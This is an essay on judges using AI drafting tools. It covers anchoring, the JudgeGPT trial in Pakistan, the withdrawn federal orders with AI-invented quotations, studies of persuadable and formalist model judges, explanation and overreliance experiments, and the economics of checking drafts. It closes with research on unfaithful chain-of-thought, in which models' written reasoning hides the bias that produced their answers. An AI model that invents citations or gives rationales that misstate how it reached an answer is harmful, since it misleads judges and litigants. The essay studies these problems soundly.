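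Agreeing with a draft takes much less work than disagreeing with it. Even if the software can write the opposite ruling in a minute, the judge needs a reason to ask for it, and she has to read the file to find one. Suppose a file takes two hours to read and one draft in twenty is wrong. A judge who reads every file and catches every mistake spends forty hours for each mistake she catches. If the tool improves until one draft in a hundred is wrong, she spends two hundred hours. Reading every file therefore becomes harder to justify as the tool improves, even though it is the only way to catch the remaining mistakes.

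Drafting with AI can save a lot of time, which also benefits the parties. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who had an AI tool redraft part of his voting-rights decision, told Bloomberg Government that checked AI drafts could have given the parties an answer in two months instead of ten (*Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025). Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, already uses AI for the first drafts of some orders.

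### Anchors in numbers and in prose

In 2006 the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published three experiments in which German legal professionals sentenced imaginary offenders. In one, participants read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice to set how many months the prosecutor demanded. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants who rolled a 3 gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight. They had rolled the dice themselves, so they can't have thought the number was evidence about the shoplifter.

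A 2021 meta-analysis by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions and found an overall effect, though many participants were students or mock jurors. The evidence applies most directly to drafts that contain a figure, such as a prison term, a bail amount or a $9,000 award of attorney fees.

It is less clear what the dice experiment implies for an order that simply grants a motion, because there is no number to drift towards. Mussweiler and Strack's theory would extend to prose. They think considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it, so someone who has just considered nine months thinks of reasons the shoplifter deserves a long sentence. If they are right, a draft ruling should be a powerful anchor, since it gives the judge the supporting facts in writing. But this is an inference, because the people in the dice experiment didn't read a draft.

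### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest study of judges working with AI text comes from Pakistan, where trial courts have fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build an assistant called JudgeGPT. The 1,559 judges who volunteered to test it came from 118 districts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

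| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The groups are uneven because demand was high and the country's judicial academy wanted more judges to get the tool with proper training. Most of the targeted group started in March or September 2024. The rest of that group and both smaller groups started in February 2025.

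JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and drew on a library of 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, the system attached the ten best-matching passages, each about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It found them by comparing keywords, whereas such systems usually compare meanings. The model's answer had footnotes that opened the passages. The model had hidden instructions to help with research, summaries, drafting and translation, and to cite only cases from the library.

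JudgeGPT's library contained law but no case files, so a judge who wanted help with a particular dispute had to choose which facts to type or paste in. The tool being tested in Los Angeles, by contrast, organises the record for the judge. JudgeGPT could pick the wrong precedents or frame the question badly, but it was unlikely to leave out material the judge had entered.

The targeted course consisted of six evening lectures with practical assignments, and it repeatedly made judges check the tool's output against its sources. The course greatly increased use of the tool. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as a fourfold increase. The gap is wider in the totals for the whole study, at 212 prompts to 25, but most of the targeted group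 had the tool for longer.

Use of JudgeGPT later fell, from 692 people logging in at least once in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, even though there were more accounts by then. Some judges may have moved to newer models elsewhere.

### More cases, and how many of them to credit to the tool

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first training group in March 2024. A district at the median share, about 20 percent, resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it would have with no judges in that group. That is 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200 cases.

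Appeals fell by less than 1 percent for a similar rise in the share of trained judges. This result is statistically weak (*p* = 0.08) and doesn't hold under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes at once, but it gives no sign that the extra rulings provoked more appeals.

The 6.3 percent increase implies a much larger one for each trained judge. The average district has about 20 judges, so a 20 percent share is four people, and 1,848 extra cases is about 460 each. A typical judge in the study decided 115 cases a month, so each trained judge would have had to speed up by a third. Yet these judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first forty weeks, less than one for every two extra cases. JudgeGPT therefore cannot have drafted most of the extra rulings one by one, though a judge can reuse a good answer many times and the course may have improved her habits in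 other ways.

The results also call for caution because volunteers were assigned to groups at random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. Districts where more judges volunteered may differ from the rest in other ways. The national total of resolved cases also rose sharply, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. The analysis removes changes common to the whole country, but not local increases that happened to coincide with the training.

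The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, though a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling error, but if the analysis used those values, a few extreme districts could account for much of the result. However, the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out each region in turn, and it stood out clearly from the estimates produced by 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. The finding that training increases use is solid, but the number of extra cases is much less certain.

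### What judges handed over

JudgeGPT saved the judges' prompts, so Mehmood and colleagues could read what the judges had asked for instead of relying on the judges' memories. A language model sorted the conversations by the judge's apparent purpose. In one category, "Substantive AI Delegation", the judge supplied little beyond the facts and asked the tool to choose the outcome, give the reasoning or write the order. One judge, for example, asked whether a man accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

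For the average judge, 18 percent of conversations fell into this category. In another 17 percent, the judge had already decided and only wanted the tool to write or edit something, and in 55 percent the judge asked for information about the law. In a separate count by type of task, direct requests for help with the outcome of a case made up 8 percent of the average judge's conversations. The median was below 1 percent, so a minority of judges made most of these requests.

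The 18 percent is approximate. A judge who had made up her mind but typed only the facts would count as delegating, but one who typed "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" would not, even if she had decided on acquittal after reading the tool's answer the day before. Still, the figure is much higher than one would guess from the survey of American federal judges, in which only about one in twenty said they used AI to inform decisions. The two countries differ in many ways, but judges may also delegate more than they report.

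Targeted training led judges to use the tool more to improve text and summarise documents, and less for open-ended legal questions, where the course had warned them that invented answers were most likely. They also used it more often for tasks in which they had already made the decision. Mehmood and colleagues did not quantify the change in delegation itself.

Even if training reduced the share of prompts that delegated something substantial, it probably increased the number, because trained judges used the tool so much more. If 18 percent of a trained judge's 200 prompts delegated something substantial, she did so 36 times. A judge with generic training and 50 prompts would have to delegate in 72 percent of them to match her.

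### Did rulings move towards what the tool proposed?

The trial can't show whether judges deferred to the tool. The researchers classified the judges' prompts without the tool's replies, and they didn't match the replies to the rulings that followed. The number of resolved cases doesn't measure deference either, since a judge who signs whatever the software writes will resolve cases quickly.

Judges with targeted training reported spending about as many hours on research as the control group. If they did resolve a third more cases in the same hours, they spent about a quarter less time on each. They may have saved that time on formatting and grammar, or they may have read less of the file.

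Appeals are a poor measure of whether a ruling was right. People appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, and a fluent judgment could discourage someone with a good case. Even when people do appeal, higher courts may take years to reverse mistakes.

Judges also submitted opinions they had written before and after the training. JudgeGPT users with targeted training had a higher share of text that a detection program classed as AI-generated, by about 8.5 percentage points. Another language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions without being told which was which. It rated the later one better in 59 percent of comparisons for this group and 42 percent for the control group, though the difference is only marginally significant. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent.

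That is a reasonable check on the measure, which covers clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. But language models are good at producing all three, and a draft that reaches the wrong result can have them too. The trained judges' opinions contained about three fewer references to statutes and precedents than the control group's average of seven. This estimate is too imprecise to rely on, but it would be worth following up because a drafting tool selects the authorities cited.

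The control group also used AI. More than half of its members described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, and the detection program attributed about 15 percent of the text in their opinions to AI. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever other AI tools judges had found for themselves.

Researchers could test whether drafts change outcomes by giving judges the same case file, randomly assigning each judge a draft that grants the motion or one that denies it, and comparing the rulings. No published experiment appears to have done this with judges and AI drafts.

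### The orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by CorMedix shareholders. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about his opinion. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed their complaints in a letter to the judge. The opinion contained quotations attributed to the defendants that they denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and wrong outcomes for some of those cases.

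In his reply, Neals blamed "human error" and said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. According to FedScoop, the draft reached the public docket before the routine reviews.

The other order came from Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi. On July 20, 2025, he paused a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The state's lawyers asked him to correct the order, and he replaced it within three days. In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the docket. His chambers had then issued an early draft without the usual reviews, including the citation check. The Committee's *Grassley Releases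 Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the errors in the two orders included misquotations of state law and references to people who had no part in the case.

In both courts, a junior staff member used the software, the review before publication never happened, and lawyers for the losing side found the mistakes. This is weak evidence of automation bias, because nobody has described a reviewer who read the draft and trusted it too much. Wingate did not say whether he had read the version that went out. The episodes do show that a court can issue an AI draft by accident, because the draft, unlike a risk score, looks like a finished order as soon as the software produces it.

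These errors were also easy to catch, because anyone can look up a quotation. The lawyers didn't need to suspect AI to find them, and Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that the letter from CorMedix's attorney did not mention possible AI use. The lawyers would have had much less to complain about if the draft had cited real sources but framed the question in a slanted way.

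In late August Neals issued a corrected opinion and again declined to dismiss the lawsuit. The invented material may never have affected the result, or the result in the original draft may have been hard to abandon once it was public, but nobody outside his chambers can tell which.

Neals responded by putting into writing a ban on using AI for research and drafting. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft, and staff must attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Printing the cases should stop an invented precedent almost every time. It wouldn't reveal an argument that the draft left out, but the second clerk might catch that if they read the whole file.

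### Leanings that a drafter could pass on

A drafting tool can change the law that comes out of a court even without making mistakes, because it may tend to decide cases differently from the judges who use it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges and GPT-4o all decided the same simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, in one of four versions. The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

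GPT-4o's decisions depended heavily on precedent and were not affected by sympathy, so Posner and Saran call it a formalist judge. Human judges had been swayed by sympathy and much less by precedent, while law students had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o respond more like the judges, but none worked.

Kieffaber's textualists would certainly prefer the formalist model, and so might a defendant whose looks could count against him with a human judge. Anyone who shares Ehrlich's view that judges should sometimes use their conscience has reason to worry, because a draft from such a model would contain no paragraph on why this defendant deserves mercy. The judge could add one, as Virginia's judges did in effect when they spared young defendants whom the score rated as high-risk. But she would be adding it to a draft that already contained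 quite persuasive legal reasons against mercy.

The experiment is small, with about eight judges for each version of a single unusual case. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may behave differently or more readily follow instructions about judging style.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer models for a different weakness. A judge should listen to argument, but the result shouldn't depend too much on who argues better. They used fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split, so neither answer was plainly wrong. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups then acted as judges, some of them the same model with different settings. Three of the four advocate models also served as judges.

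Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time against any other. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from that. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those cases, the judge's persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If an advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the difference between 75 percent and 50 percent.

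Stronger advocates won more often in all twenty set-ups, with average win rates between 58 and 71 percent. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won 63 percent of cases before the least persuadable judge and over 90 percent before the most persuadable. Large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) did better than most as judges, with the stronger side winning about 60 to 63 percent of cases on average. Giving a model more room to reason had mixed effects.

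Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that "we cannot treat AI models in the legal domain as objective analysts". The results support that, but they don't establish that the models are worse than human judges, because the main experiment didn't include any. Clients presumably pay more for better lawyers because human judges are persuadable too. In a case that could go either way, the better argument arguably ought to win more than half the time. A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign either, since Suttle and Lillis found that some models seemed hard to persuade only because they couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

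The worry about persuadable judges becomes more serious when software drafts the decision and a human signs it. A judge reading a brief knows who is arguing and discounts the argument accordingly. If the model adopts the stronger side's framing, she gets the same argument in a draft that looks neutral. Rodriguez suspected this problem in a real case, where he thought his tool had picked the plaintiffs' legal standard because they filed more briefs. People who write their own court papers, such as prisoners challenging a conviction, are most at risk.

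The newest models in the persuadability study came out in late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Better models will probably invent fewer citations. There is less reason to expect them to stop leaning towards precedent or the better-argued side, since many lawyers would regard both tendencies, in moderation, as signs of skill.

### Lawyers reading AI text

Experts do not seem to find AI legal writing inferior, even when they can't see who wrote it. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions for contracts courses, then rated AI's answers higher than one another's. The AI's answers may well have deserved the higher ratings, but the result means that a judge is unlikely to be alerted to a wrong draft by bad writing.

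The form of the AI's help also matters. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 law students to find passages in the complaints that open lawsuits and to judge the complaints' quality. Each student had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the document, both, or no help. Highlighting cut the time taken by 30 percent with no loss of measured quality. The summary made no difference, and students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone.

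These were students doing a narrow task, and a one-sentence summary is very different from a draft ruling. But highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, an attraction for courts that the speed figures don't measure. A judge who follows the marks through the builder's opposition at least turns the pages, and might notice page forty even if the software had not marked it.

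## Do explanations make people check a machine's advice?

In experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Highlighting passages in the builder's opposition sends the judge back to the file, but most systems use other kinds of explanation. These are meant to help the judge notice when the software is wrong by showing why it wrote "granted".

### Five kinds of explanation

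A court could show a judge any of these, alone or together.

| Kind | Example | What the judge can check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor weights | "7 of the 12 points come from a pending case" | Whether the case is still pending |
| Similar past cases | "Judges granted these three motions" | Whether the motions were really alike |
| What would have changed the result | "Without the pending case, the score would be 5 and the risk low" | Whether the result depends on a doubtful fact |
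| Cited sources | A link to page 12 of the opposition | Whether the page supports the draft |
| Written rationale | A paragraph on why the emails are relevant | Whether the argument makes sense |

A link takes a judge straight to the file, but a judge can read an entire written rationale without opening the file. Researchers call such a rationale an explanation even if it only argues that the answer is right and doesn't describe how the model reached it.

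In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes whether an explanation seems coherent to people, whether it helps them decide better, and whether it accurately describes how the model works. An explanation can easily seem coherent without helping people decide better or describing the model accurately. It can also misdescribe how the model works and still be useful, for example if it quotes a page that contradicts the draft.

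### Early experiments on both sides

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies had been more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

They therefore used AI that was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the law school questions. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words, and for the law school questions it was a sentence or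 two of argument. The researchers wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

People with AI help beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people scored 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the words behind the answer. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, by contrast, most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided, and explanations improved their accuracy on those mistakes by about 5 percent.

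Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They had more reason to doubt the AI, but still had to work out the right answer themselves.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that explanations had failed because they hadn't made checking easier. In five experiments, they gave 731 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

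In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the path. The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

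These results show that explanations can work, but the conditions were very favourable. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and one glance at the wall was enough to reject it. The closest equivalent in a draft ruling is a quotation linked to its page, which a judge can check in seconds. A written rationale is more like the list of directions, because the judge has to trace it through the file step by step. If the draft overlooks page forty of the file, it contains no visible flaw that would reveal the omission.

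Factor weights and contrasting examples may help even less. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that these explanations give only a rough idea of a system's tendencies and don't necessarily show whether a particular answer is right. Neither team tested explanations based on similar past cases or on what would have changed the result, so their findings apply less directly to those.

### Answers with explanations and sources

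In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the kind of explanation that chatbots now write by default. Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

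| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more often with the wrong ones than the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier work. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

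Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta's answer was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open any. People who clicked may have been more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so opening one often revealed that Theta was wrong. In practice a source may seem to support a wrong answer, and the dermatologists described earlier usually gave up a correct judgement when that happened.

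Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it didn't. The researchers didn't introduce the contradictions deliberately, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. But it suggests that a polished explanation for a wrong answer misleads more people than a clumsy one, and newer models write more polished text.

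The best format depends on the model's accuracy and on what a court wants to measure. Theta was right half the time, and people scored slightly better with sources alone (52.6 percent) than with sources and an explanation (51.5 percent). If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they would score about 69 percent with sources alone and 74 percent with both. With such a model, a court that looked only at overall accuracy would add the explanation, but its judges would then accept more of the model's mistakes.

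Sources can't help a reader check something the text leaves out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, with advice from a language model. The researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice. In experiments with 200 and 300 people, those who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to notice that information was missing. In the larger experiment, which assigned the advice at random, seeing the advice also made people more confident in the AI and in themselves. Planning a dinner party is very different from deciding a motion, but a judge whose draft omits key information is in much the same position.

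People may also reuse an AI's text in their own writing. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, an experiment with 47 participants, Welzel and Vincent (2026) found that people who saw a complete AI answer about a short story reused some of its wording and tone. People who saw only an outline had a different task, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the format mattered.

In a review, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which explanations and similar measures improved people's reliance on AI, five in which they made it worse and six with no clear effect.

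### The parole experiment

An explanation can also warn people that a system may be biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 American adults with no special expertise decided whether to grant parole. They saw profiles adapted from Florida arrest records, paired with photographs of other people. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how far the AI was biased against an ethnic group. The researchers varied the order.

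No real AI was involved. The researchers made the recommendations right half the time for every group and generated the charts from random numbers.

In the study, decisions became fairer when people received recommendations. When people decided alone, their accuracy for black and white candidates differed by an average of 27 percentage points. The gap was 17 points with recommendations and 11 with recommendations and charts. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent throughout.

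The study's design may largely explain the fairness result. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a gap between two groups is noisier when it comes from fewer decisions. An unbiased person who was right 60 percent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points by chance, and the reported gaps are no larger. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the uneven numbers of decisions wouldn't matter, but these figures suggest that they did.

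The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured by how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement was 58.9 percent without the charts and 56.6 percent with them (*p* = 0.305). There was little deference to reduce, since someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about half of them. The charts also gave people no way to tell which recommendations were wrong. A judge who learns that a tool is harsh on black defendants in general still doesn't know whether it is too harsh on the one in front of her. People also found the system harder to use with the charts, rating its ease of use 65 out of 100 instead of 73.

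### When is a check worth making?

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their maze results by costs and benefits. People check advice when checking seems worth the effort. In its simplest form, a person checks when

*C* < *p* × *L*,

where *C* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, and *L* is the loss if a mistake gets through. (This assumes that the check would catch the mistake.)

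Suppose that 5 percent of drafts are wrong and that a mistake takes the judge 200 minutes to fix, because she has to hold another hearing and write a new order. If she signs without checking, she loses an average of 0.05 × 200 = 10 minutes per draft. A 6-minute check therefore saves her time on average, but a 20-minute check does not. If the tool improves until only 2 percent of drafts are wrong, the average loss falls to 4 minutes and even the 6-minute check is no longer worth making.

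The relevant *p* is what the judge believes, which may be far from the truth. This could explain why the experiments disagree. People check more when a path drawn on a maze makes checking easier. A fluent paragraph makes the answer seem more likely to be right but does little to make checking easier, so people check less. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were more confident in their final answers when they saw an explanation, even when Theta was wrong. A visible contradiction has the opposite effect because it makes the answer seem more likely to be wrong without requiring any effort from the reader.

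Some mistakes are much easier to find than others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, assumes that a light check catches obvious errors and that a deeper one takes more effort. For a draft ruling, a light check might mean opening each citation, which would catch an invented case. A deeper check means reading the whole opposition, including page forty. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, argues that when work depends heavily on judgement, checking it takes nearly as much effort as deciding. If that is true of contested motions, linked citations will make light checks more common but leave deeper ones about as rare as before.

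### Better models and fewer checks

With the same numbers, the 6-minute check is not worthwhile when the error rate is below 3 percent, since 0.03 × 200 = 6. A judge whose tool is wrong 5 percent of the time therefore keeps checking and, if the check catches every error, signs no wrong orders. If the tool is wrong only 2 percent of the time, she stops checking and signs two wrong orders in every hundred. The more accurate tool leads to more wrong orders, even though she has behaved sensibly by her own accounting.

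Real checking isn't all or nothing, because a judge can look for two minutes or for twenty. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models it as a search in which the chance of having missed a mistake falls steadily as the reader keeps looking. In Lijo's main example, it takes an average of 5 minutes to find a mistake and 10 to fix it, while a missed one costs 600 minutes later. The error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile is

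*q*† = 5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85 percent.

If the tool's error rate *q* is higher than that, the best time to spend checking is 5 × ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. That is about 12 minutes when 10 percent of drafts are wrong, and less than one minute when 1 percent are. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a mistake. A more accurate tool saves the reader time, but the number of mistakes that reach the parties doesn't fall until the tool is accurate enough for the reader to stop checking.

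In this model, halving the average time it takes to find a mistake, from 5 minutes to 2.5, also halves the share of drafts that go out wrong. That is a good argument for spending money on links and highlighting to speed up checking, even when a more accurate AI system is available.

Readers who trust the tool too much lose more than they gain. Suppose the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time but the reader thinks it is wrong only 1 percent of the time. She saves about 12 minutes on each draft but lets through ten times as many mistakes. When those mistakes are counted, she is about 33 minutes worse off per draft. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers that checked figures in business briefs. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead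 of none. The reviewers were software following stated costs, so the result supports this reasoning but doesn't show how people behave.

People may do worse than the model predicts, because it assumes that they spot rare mistakes as well as common ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, notes that human inspectors are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate, but judges earn the same salary whether or not they catch mistakes.

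A judge also needs some way to learn the tool's error rate. If someone properly checks 100 drafts of the same kind and finds no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident only that the tool is wrong in no more than about 3 percent of such drafts. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 drafts without a mistake to establish a rate below 0.85 percent.

### When the litigant bears the loss

The 200 minutes in the first example are the judge's own time. If her order sends the builder on a pointless search for documents, he might lose 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes. With a tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time, skipping the check loses the judge an average of 4 minutes and the builder 60. Counting both, even the 20-minute check saves more than three times as much time as it takes. But the judge has to do the check, and most of the time it saves is the builder's.

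Lijo's model avoids this problem by assuming that the reader counts the whole loss, whoever bears it. If she counted only a third of the 600 minutes, the share of drafts sent out with a mistake would rise from 0.85 percent to about 2.6 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem among software reviewers. When the harm from a missed defect feels remote, a shallow review becomes the rational choice even for someone who intends to be careful.

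Most judges care what happens to the people in their courtrooms, and many would check a draft without any personal incentive. The maze experiment on incentives can't show how much this concern motivates checking, because the participants were protecting their own bonuses. But the consequences of a mistake for the judge depend partly on whether anyone complains. If judges respond to those consequences at all, they will check least carefully when the losing side has no lawyer and can't afford an appeal, even if that side is a prisoner challenging a conviction who may lose years through a mistake.

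Years in prison can't be converted into minutes of a judge's time, so in such cases *L* may have no sensible value. The account also treats checking as optional whenever mistakes are rare enough, but the courts in Anderson, Crinion and Cojocaru expected the judge to consider both sides in every case, however likely the first draft was to be right. The builder would happily spend twenty minutes checking the draft himself, but he can only do so if the court shows it to him.

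## Can a judge adopt reasons that a model wrote?

A judge can adopt reasons as her own even if she wrote none of them. The courts in Anderson, Crinion and Cojocaru accepted this for text that judges had copied from a party's lawyer, and nothing in their reasoning depends on who wrote the text. But to make a draft her own, she has to do more than find it persuasive, because a language model could probably have written an equally persuasive draft for the other side.

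### Explanations and reasons

Suppose the builder loses the motion over his emails and asks why. An explanation would be that the software's search step picked six passages from the homeowner's brief and only one from his opposition, whereas a reason for the ruling would be that the emails bear on why the roof leaked and his office can find them in an afternoon.

Good reasons can support a decision even when the explanation of how it was reached is embarrassing. Rodriguez's tool may have picked the plaintiffs' legal standard because of the number of briefs. That wouldn't justify the choice, but Rodriguez had chosen the same standard himself on legal grounds. Similarly, a judge might rule against a builder because she once hired a bad one, and still write an order that is correct in every line. Some laws give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but even with a perfect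 account of how the model arrived at "granted", the builder wouldn't learn why he deserved to lose.

### What reasons are for

Reasons let the losing side see why it lost. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) argues that because a court order is backed by force, and the losing side must comply whether or not it agrees, the court owes that side a defence of the order that it could in principle understand and accept. South Africa's Constitutional Court, quoted in Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, describes reasons as the way judges "ordinarily account for their decisions". Reasons also give a higher court something to review. If the judge writes only "motion granted", an appeals court has to guess whether the judge applied the right test.

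A judge who gives reasons also takes on a commitment in later cases. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued this in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and Schauer (2009) restates it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one on other days with the same forecast. When California's Supreme Court ruled against a father whose son had died under a sand pile, its reason covered sand piles in general. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people will rely on the reason and the court has presumptively bound itself to follow it.

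Courts sometimes give reasons broader than they are later willing to follow. In 1948 the US Supreme Court held that when a court enforces a racial restriction in a property deed, the private discrimination becomes the state's own. Taken literally, that reason would also apply when courts enforce wills and trespass law, but the Court did not extend it that far in later cases.

Writing out the reasons tests the judge's own view. Judges use the phrase "it won't write" when a result seemed right until they tried to justify it on paper (Oldfather, 2008, *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*).

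Reasons drafted by a model can serve two of their purposes fairly well, because the parties can read them and an appeals court can review them. The other two purposes depend on the judge. Reasons should indicate how she will decide later cases, but they are a poor guide to that if she hasn't read them. Writing reasons also tests her view of the case, and she misses that test if she receives a finished draft.

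### Where a model's rationale comes from

The way a language model generates text does not ensure that its justification describes what led it to propose "granted". Current models write out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning affects the answer, but so can other influences that do not appear in it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each pair compares two things, such as the release dates of two films or how far south two places are, and the second question swaps their names. The swap reverses the correct answer, so a model that answers yes to both questions, or no to both, has contradicted itself. They told 15 models to reason step by step before answering, ten times for each question, and used another model to record whether each answer was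 yes or no.

A few contradictions could be chance, so the researchers counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model leaned towards yes or towards no.
- The version it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

When a pair meets all three, the lean probably produced the wrong answers, and the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

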